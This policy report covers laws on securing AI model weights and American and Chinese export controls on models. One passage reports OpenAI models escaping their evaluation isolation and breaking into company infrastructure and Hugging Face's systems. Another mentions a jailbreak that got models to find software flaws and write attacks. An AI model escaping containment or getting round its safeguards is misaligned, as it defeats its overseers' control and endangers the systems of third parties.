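The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring a level of security. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a company that fails to do so up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

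Developers can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by following the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it. In its security chapter, signatories promise to define a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers they intend to stop. These must include insiders, non-state outsiders, and any other attackers the developer expects. Signatories must then meet the goal with measures such as keeping a register of every device that holds model weights and running background checks on staff who could access the weights.

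A March 2025 draft of the code set RAND's SL3 as the minimum. The final version has no numbered minimum, so the developer largely chooses the level, although the Commission can still decide that the level is inadequate.

The code also exempts any model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public. This is sensible, but the best open-weight model is only about three months behind on a general index, so the duty to protect a model could lapse within months of its release. If "capabilities" means overall ability, the exemption could also cover a model that is still unusually good at something dangerous.

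### Laws that require a plan

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Among other things, the framework must describe the company's "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer".

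The state can therefore fine a company up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own plan or making false statements about it, but it cannot easily punish a company for following a weak plan. The embarrassment of a public violation may deter a company with billions in revenue more than the fine would.

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and used it for research, this provision would not require the developer to tell the state. So the law will do little to make the public record of thefts more complete.

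New York's RAISE Act originally went further. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 called for "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections", including against sophisticated actors. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after the legislature agreed to amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. From January 2027, large developers will have to publish and follow their safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

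Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which also takes effect in January 2027. The privacy lawyer Lisa Nee, in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*, describes it as requiring large developers to adopt "cybersecurity safeguards against theft, tampering and unauthorized access" for their weights. California requires developers to describe their safeguards and to implement what they publish. Whether the Illinois duty is stricter depends on whether the state or the company decides which safeguards are enough, and Nee mentions no required level.

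The security provisions in the European and Californian rules focus on the model and its weights, and neither set of rules has a comparable standard for protecting research methods. A developer could therefore meet its legal duties in full even if its researchers discussed its best ideas at conferences.

### Evidence that companies comply

Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with the European and Californian rules, describes encrypted weights, detailed access logs, approval by more than one person, and limits on outgoing connections. OpenAI also reports a SOC 2 Type II audit, in which an accountant examines whether a company's controls worked as described over a period of months, and ISO 27001 certification, which covers how a company manages information security. These standard outside checks are useful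 against ordinary negligence, but they aren't designed to measure whether a state could steal the weights.

About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed its own procedures, but not whether its protections work. Separate outside reviewers must examine a risk report if it covers a model that has crossed the AI-research threshold and its public version leaves out important information. Since July 2026, Anthropic has promised to show the complete reports to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with regular clearance. It gives compartmentalisation as a reason for the change, so tighter secrecy has also reduced the number of people inside the company who can check its reasoning.

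In 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and had left basic techniques out of some tests. These admissions are a good sign, but they concern how the company measured its models' abilities, not its security.

Google gives outsiders less to check. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis by a member of the research organisation GovAI, welcomes SL2+ but notes that Google does not say when it would involve outside experts or what they would see.

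OpenAI's rules faced a more serious test in the summer of 2026, when its models escaped the systems meant to isolate them during internal evaluations of their hacking ability. The models broke into parts of the company's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that its forthcoming model Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, and its *Path to Astra* confirmed this on 1 September. In its 2025 framework, the company had expected to update its rules before it had any such model, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that it was still rewriting them in mid-August.

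OpenAI accepted substantial delays. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. The company's largest planned run was still on hold when it published the paper, and many other jobs had to wait until engineers moved them to better isolated systems. Monitoring alone added roughly 20% to the compute needed for the work it covered.

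These measures were mainly meant to stop models from escaping, but many of them also help prevent theft. Isolated networks and fewer standing privileges make it harder for a hacker, an employee or the model itself to copy the weights. In November OpenAI announced that researchers from an outside firm, Cathedral, would use its models to look for further weaknesses. If OpenAI published the results, they would be better evidence than another certificate.

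Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, to improve security and alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay on 30 November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. No particular incident had prompted it, and smaller-scale research continued. Six weeks is almost half of the 93 days by which the best open-weight model trailed that week, so the delay shows that Anthropic was willing to sacrifice substantial time for better security. Outsiders cannot tell, however, how much its security improved or how much of the delay was for alignment.

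### The cost objection

The strongest reason for companies to hold back on security is that it slows them down. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, takes this objection seriously in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*. He defines a "security doomer" as someone who thinks that developers cannot protect AI from sophisticated states, or that trying would slow research too much to be worth it.

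Brundage concedes several points to the doomers. An attacker has to succeed only once, and may spend as much as the $1 billion that Stuxnet, the cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme, reportedly cost. No leading company is more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor, so a company could not stay competitive if a security measure halved its research speed or annoyed its researchers so much that they left for a rival. Like Thiergart, he rejects requiring government clearances for everyone, because this could destroy the advantage the clearances were supposed to protect.

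A simple calculation shows why the size of the lead matters. Suppose extra security slows research by a fraction s for a year, the lead is L months, and without the extra security there is a probability p that a theft will wipe out the lead. Security then saves more of the lead than it costs if

12s < pL

With a three-month lead and a 50% chance of theft, the company can accept a slowdown of up to 12.5%. With a seven-month lead, the average American lead over China since 2023, it can accept up to 29%. The formula overstates the value of security in one respect, because a stolen model goes out of date and the theft therefore doesn't erase the lead permanently. But it ignores the harm that terrorists or criminals could do with the model, which may be the best reason to protect it.

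A company that slows down alone to improve its security benefits the country but loses ground, mainly to other American companies, which are unlikely to steal its weights. If every American developer had to meet the same standard, none would fall behind the others by doing so, and the slowdown would matter only in relation to foreign competitors. This is a good argument for a legal minimum, which neither California nor the EU has set in concrete terms.

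Brundage proposes protecting fewer things very well. He thinks guarding most algorithmic secrets would cost too much, but that a developer can lock the weights away while employees and customers keep using the model. He compares weights to the private keys behind secure internet connections, which companies keep in vaults even though billions of people rely on them every day.

He also wants companies and governments to share the cost. Governments could fund confidential computing research and open-source software that lets employees use and adapt a model without being able to copy it. Companies would then buy or download much of their security instead of developing it themselves.

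This is persuasive for weights but less so for the lead as a whole, because a rival with enough chips could still use the secrets that Brundage would leave less protected. He replies that secrets are valuable only to those with computing hardware, which governments can control relatively easily. His case for focusing on weights therefore assumes that chip controls, or some other limit on hardware, continue to work.

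Brundage's standard for success is that stealing a model should cost much more than recreating it. Chip controls make that standard harder to meet. A state that can buy chips freely might spend $200 million training a comparable model rather than risk $1 billion on an attack. A state that cannot get the chips may be unable to recreate the model at any price, so even a very expensive theft could be worthwhile.

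### Starting the slow work early

Those who want work on extreme security to begin immediately have another answer to the cost objection. The SL5 Task Force wants companies to prepare only the parts of its draft standard that take longest to put in place, and to activate the rest if they need it. This preparation costs money but need not slow current research much. The critique of OpenAI's framework also calls for the company to plan how it will keep the option of SL5 open.

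By April 2026, Anthropic had launched its planned "moonshot" security projects, which explore unconventional ways to stop the world's best-resourced attackers. The projects do not commit the company to use the results.

Preparation could be wasted if models never become valuable enough to need such protection, or if the hardware is obsolete by the time they do. But a company that waits for proof of danger may be unable to secure its models quickly, however much it spends. Even a well-prepared company would have to decide to activate SL5 before it had trained the model it wanted to protect, because the task force's six-month target for activation is about twice the current lag of the best open-weight model.

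## Export controls on weights: three attempts

A company with excellent security may still send its weights abroad on purpose, for example to a data centre that gives nearby customers faster service. Security rules cover how the company guards the weights there, while export controls determine whether it may send them at all. In 2025 and 2026 the American and Chinese governments extended export controls to AI models, but they disagreed about what counts as exporting one.

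### The Diffusion Framework

The Biden administration issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion on 13 January 2025, a week before it left office. The framework added a Commerce Department export control code, 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced closed models. The code applied to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in Biden's 2023 executive order.

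A company needed a licence to send such weights to anyone in any country, but exceptions removed much of the burden. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025), companies headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries could send weights without a licence, except to countries under an American arms embargo, such as China.

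The framework also covered some weights that companies trained outside the United States, if they used advanced chips made with American technology or equipment. The government's legal claim over these models was based on the American technology used to make the chips, so it would not have applied to models trained on chips made entirely without that technology.

The Bureau of Industry and Security justified controlling chips and weights together on the grounds that each control applies to a different stage of making a model. Chip licences let the government influence where training happens, and weight licences cover the file that training produces. The bureau considered this file especially valuable because others could often find a model's architecture and code in public documents, or reverse-engineer them more easily than they could train new weights. This helps explain why 4E091 covers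 weights and not algorithmic insights.

The bureau also thought that sending weights abroad increased the risk of theft or diversion, even in an allied country with strong export controls. But it did not want to require all weights to stay in the United States, because American companies might need to store models near their foreign customers to serve them well. So it allowed storage abroad "only under stringent security conditions", and tried to steer the largest clusters towards low-risk countries. An American company with the broadest authorisation to build data centres abroad had to keep at least half of its controlled chips in the United States, and at least three quarters in the United States and allied countries combined. It could put no more than 7% in any single country outside that group.

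The threshold left out some important models. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 used 4% of the threshold compute and OpenAI's o1 perhaps 40%. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a developer could match a model at the threshold two years later with about a ninth of the compute. The newest frontier models would probably still have exceeded the threshold, because their training compute grows even faster than algorithms improve. The bureau also described 10²⁶ as only the initial figure.

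Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the framework. On 13 May the Commerce Department, now under President Trump, announced that it would rescind the framework, saying it "would have stifled American innovation". Later accounts describe the outcome differently. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* refers to the planned rescission, while the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) refers to a policy of non-enforcement.

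These accounts are compatible. Rescinding a regulation requires a formal notice, not just an announcement, and Mayer Brown still described the framework as unenforced on 30 June 2026. The control on weights therefore seems to have remained in the regulations until at least that date, though it never took practical effect.

### The letters to Anthropic

Thirteen months after dropping the framework, the administration imposed a much broader control on a single company. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter covering that model and the more restricted Mythos 5. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. American export law can treat releasing technology to a foreigner inside the country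 as a "deemed export" to that person's home country.

The concern was a jailbreak researchers had reportedly found, which let users bypass the models' safeguards to search for unknown software flaws and write working attacks. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports that Amazon had raised the problem, and that the administration thought Anthropic had failed to respond seriously. Anthropic considered the weaknesses minor and common to other models.

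Anthropic said it could not block only foreign users at short notice. An online service may know a customer's payment details and approximate location, but usually has no reason to ask about citizenship. A business customer may also share access among employees of many nationalities. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the letter did not cover.

Access to Mythos 5 returned before access to Fable 5. In a letter of 26 June, Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic said the approved organisations were American and operated or defended critical infrastructure. Lutnick left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place and reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

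Commerce withdrew the order on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it. The withdrawal appears in the following week's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a trade bulletin from Shenzhen's commerce development centre.

Lutnick wrote on 26 June that suitable safeguards were in place and that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on standards and future releases. But Axios notes that nobody had explained how Anthropic dealt with the original concerns. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the models had become safer or the government had changed its mind about the risk.

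The government could also get a similar result without an order. On the day of Lutnick's second letter, another developer released its new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request. A company that expects to need the government's goodwill may comply even if the government could not enforce the request in court.

### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Lutnick had used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a licence for exports that would not otherwise require one. Commerce has often used such letters to stop chip sales to particular Chinese customers. Just Security calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

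According to Mayer Brown, Lutnick gave two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require licences when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual basis for that concern, but finds no precedent for using it to restrict every foreigner in the world.

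The harder legal problem was that Anthropic's customers sent questions to a model on its servers and never received the weights. A control on the weights alone would not have covered this use, so Commerce had to treat the model itself as controlled technology and access to it as a "release" of that technology.

That position has considerable problems. The law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick did not identify which controlled item the models were needed for. Commerce had also written in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export if no software or technology is transferred. Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to let Commerce regulate such access, which suggests that Commerce did not already have that power.

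Commerce's best argument is the practical point that a foreign intelligence service can use a working attack from a hosted model without possessing the weights. Mayer Brown accordingly suggests a narrower reading, in which the government was trying to control these models' offensive outputs and was not claiming authority over AI models in general. But a rule on that basis could specify the dangerous outputs and cover only those, whereas the June order also covered a Canadian asking for help with a spreadsheet.

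A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce has withdrawn the order, so the court may never rule on that argument. The older opinions favour the customer, but companies now know that the government is willing to treat access as an export.

### China's Announcement No. 48

Four months later, the Chinese government proposed export controls on AI models that would leave most online access unrestricted. In *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), or Announcement No. 48, the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed on 16 October to add 40 technologies to the export-control catalogue. Of these, 23 concern AI, including large models, software agents and computing clusters, and the rest concern biomedicine and solar power.

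The catalogue bans the export of some technologies and requires a licence for others. Chan (2026), in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, reports that the licence requirement could extend to models with at least two trillion parameters or with certain world-leading capabilities. The ban would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and agents for national defence and critical infrastructure.

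The proposed lists cover methods as well as models. The ministries would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and require licences for technology that helps find software vulnerabilities. The lists also include several chip-design technologies. Covering methods comes closer to protecting algorithmic insights than the American control on weights did.

China's parameter threshold would select different models from the American compute threshold. A common estimate of training compute is

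operations ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Many large models use only a small fraction of their parameters at a time. The two models in this table are invented, but their sizes are realistic.

| | Sparse model | Dense model |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 2 trillion | 1 trillion |
| Parameters used per token | 50 billion | 1 trillion |
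| Training tokens | 30 trillion | 30 trillion |
| Training operations | 9 × 10²⁴ | 1.8 × 10²⁶ |
| Reaches the American threshold | No | Yes |
| Reaches the Chinese parameter threshold | Yes | No |

Parameters are easier to check than training compute, because anyone with the file can count them, while compute figures have to come from the developer's records. But parameter count predicts what a model can do less well than compute does, and a developer could avoid the threshold by stopping just short of two trillion. The alternative capabilities test could catch such a model if officials apply it well.

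In CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a Commerce Ministry spokesperson says the main question is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad would count as an export, although a company using its own foreign cloud could get an automatic licence. Serving foreign customers through an app, website or programming interface would not count, nor would installing a lightweight version on a user's device. Commerce took a similar position in its advisory opinions before 2026.

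The spokesperson's main reason for the AI controls was security, including the danger that criminals or other hostile groups would use AI to attack critical systems. Chinese analysts cited in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) gave a more commercial explanation. They said China used to depend on imported technology but now exports its own, so it has more to lose when core technology leaves the country.

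### The registration duty

The catalogue is still a draft, but exporters have had to register since the day of the announcement. Before exporting a listed technology, a company must tell the Commerce Ministry who will receive it, in which country, for what purpose and at roughly what price. The requirement applies when a company sells the technology, licenses it for use abroad or comes under a foreign owner's control. It also covers exports already under way on 16 October. Companies have to decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

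DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered by 22 October to release models openly and license them for use abroad, according to a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster. The ministries require only registration during the interim period, although *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article, describes this as an approval. Registering is closer to filing a notice than to getting a licence, and it gives officials information about planned exports and a chance to object informally.

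Public comments closed on 15 November. No final catalogue appears to have come out by early December, so the registration duty is still the only part that binds exporters. The ministries could still change the thresholds.

### Files, access and know-how

| | Diffusion Framework | June letters | Announcement No. 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending closed weights abroad | Licence, with broad exceptions | Licence for the named models | Registration now; licence proposed for restricted models |
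| Online use by foreigners | Outside the control on weights | Licence | Excluded from the proposed control |
| Know-how | Outside the control on weights | No separate control | Some methods restricted or banned under the draft |
| Weights already public | Exempt | Did not arise | Exempt |
| Legal effect by December 2026 | Never enforced | Withdrawn after 18 days | Registration in force |

Controls on files still let developers sell a model's outputs, so they do little to prevent distillation. Controls on access can restrict distillation, but they also affect every ordinary foreign customer. Controls on know-how cover the most valuable secrets in principle, but officials can inspect a file transfer much more easily than a conversation between engineers.

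### Why published weights escape

Both governments exempt weights that are already public. A licence cannot keep a file from a rival who has downloaded it, and American export regulations have long excluded most published information. In July 2024 another Commerce agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, found too little evidence to justify restricting open-weight models and recommended that the government monitor the risks instead.

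The Diffusion Framework extended this exemption to closed models weaker than the best open-weight ones, even if their training had exceeded 10²⁶ operations. Control over a model could therefore have lapsed within months, as with the similar exemption in the EU's Code of Practice. The exemption would also have let foreign developers influence the scope of an American control. If the framework had been in force, the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro could have exempted the weights of every weaker American model.

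Oddly, the exemption also means that a developer might need a licence to send its weights privately to one foreign company but not to publish them for the whole world, which would spread them further. Few companies would give away their best model just to avoid a licence application.

China, by contrast, would require a developer to get a licence before publishing a restricted model. The spokesperson listed open-sourcing among the exports that would get this licence automatically, almost as soon as the company files. Once public, the model would leave the control system, but the government could slow or stop future releases by making the licence less automatic. In *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), an opinion column in The Straits Times, Catherine Thorbecke similarly argues that Beijing is still allowing open releases while making clear that it can stop them.

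Open-weight releases have continued so far. Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 19 days after the registration duty began. This is reasonable evidence that the interim rules do not amount to a ban on strong open-weight models, but it is little guide to how officials would use a licensing power once they had it.

### Free speech in the United States

If the US government tried to require a license to publish, the First Amendment would be an obstacle. Courts are very suspicious of prior restraints, which require people to get permission before they speak or publish.

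The closest precedents come from encryption. In the 1990s the American government required export licences for many encryption programs, and the mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued for the right to publish one. In 1999 a panel of a federal appeals court held that Bernstein's source code was expression and that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint. The court later withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before they did. In *Junger v. Daley* in 2000, another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, but held that the government can regulate what the code does more freely than what it expresses.

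Weights are harder to defend as speech than source code is. Programmers write code partly for other people to read, but people learn little from reading the numbers in a weight file. A government lawyer could argue that the file is a tool and that restricting it has nothing to do with suppressing ideas. A developer could answer that researchers study weights to understand how models work, and that a licence requirement would stop the developer from sharing a scientific result.

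The government's legal case would be strongest against a private sale to a foreign customer and weakest against a researcher who wanted to publish a model's weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security exempted published weights, and so avoided the case it was most likely to lose. The encryption disputes also suggest that the government might have to show a specific and serious danger before a court would let it block publication.

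The June letters raise a different speech question because they restricted the use of a service. Foreigners outside the United States generally cannot rely on the First Amendment, but people living in the country can. Anthropic's shutdown also cut off Americans. Courts have not settled whether asking a chatbot for information is protected as reading a book is. The government could argue that Anthropic chose to disable the models for people the order did not cover, though Anthropic said it had no workable alternative.

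### What the controls cost allies

The Diffusion Framework gave 18 allies and partners favourable access to chips but left out many friendly countries. Poland, a NATO member, faced a limit on chip imports under the ordinary rules. The exception for weights depended on where a company had its headquarters, so an American developer could still have served Polish customers from a local data centre if it met the security conditions. A Polish developer would have had a harder time exporting a comparable model trained on chips covered by the rule.

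The June order gave allies no special treatment. Axios reports that it weakened the cyber capabilities of allies worldwide, because they lost models they had been using. American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first, so foreign hospitals and power companies that wanted to find flaws in their own software had to wait longer. Attackers who already had another model could keep working in the meantime.

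A short interruption can have a longer effect if customers conclude that it might happen again. That risk strengthens Gomes's argument for open weights, since a government that relies on an American company's servers can lose access in a day. It also makes Chinese open-weight models more attractive, since they include the best open-weight models available.

China's draft reduces that attraction somewhat. Thorbecke points out that start-ups and research institutions abroad have come to depend on cheap Chinese models. They can keep the versions they have, but these will go out of date if Beijing stops new releases. The spokesperson promised easier technology exports for members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which gives China a way to reward countries that join. American and Chinese controls may therefore both encourage other countries to develop their own models, although few have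 enough chips to do so at the frontier.

### Whom an export control can stop

Export controls work mainly on companies that would otherwise make a transfer openly. A company with lawyers, customers and assets in the United States has strong reasons to obey. Anthropic complied almost at once in June, at considerable cost to itself. A thief has already decided to break the law, so an additional licence requirement will rarely deter them much.

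The known leaks illustrate this limit. Meta trained the largest LLaMA model, with 65 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 5.5 × 10²³ operations. That is about 1/180 of the framework's threshold, so 4E091 would not have applied even if it had existed in 2023. Linwei Ding took know-how about chips and clusters, which a control on weights does not cover, and doing so was already a crime. A licence requirement could have added penalties for the companies accused of distilling Claude, but they could have evaded it the same way as Anthropic's ban on Chinese customers.

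A control could still make theft less likely by reducing the number of places where weights are stored. Suppose a developer keeps copies in ten data centres, and each has an independent 2% chance of losing them in a year. The chance of at least one loss is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

With five data centres it falls to about 10%. The figures are illustrative, and a thief who can enter the developer's central network may not need access to any particular data centre. Still, an export control could plausibly protect weights in this way even if it caught no smugglers.

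None of the three cases tests that effect. The framework never changed where companies stored their weights. The June order was in force for 18 days and mostly restricted access to models whose weights stayed with Anthropic. At least two major developers quickly complied with China's registration duty, but they registered to send technology abroad, not because officials had stopped them. Better evidence would include refused licences, cancelled transfers or a fall in the number of foreign sites that hold frontier weights.

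Even that evidence would not directly show whether a rival had fallen further behind, because a company that could not get a model's weights might soon train a nearly equivalent model itself. The part of the Diffusion Framework most relevant to preventing theft was its security conditions for storing weights abroad, which no company ever had to meet.
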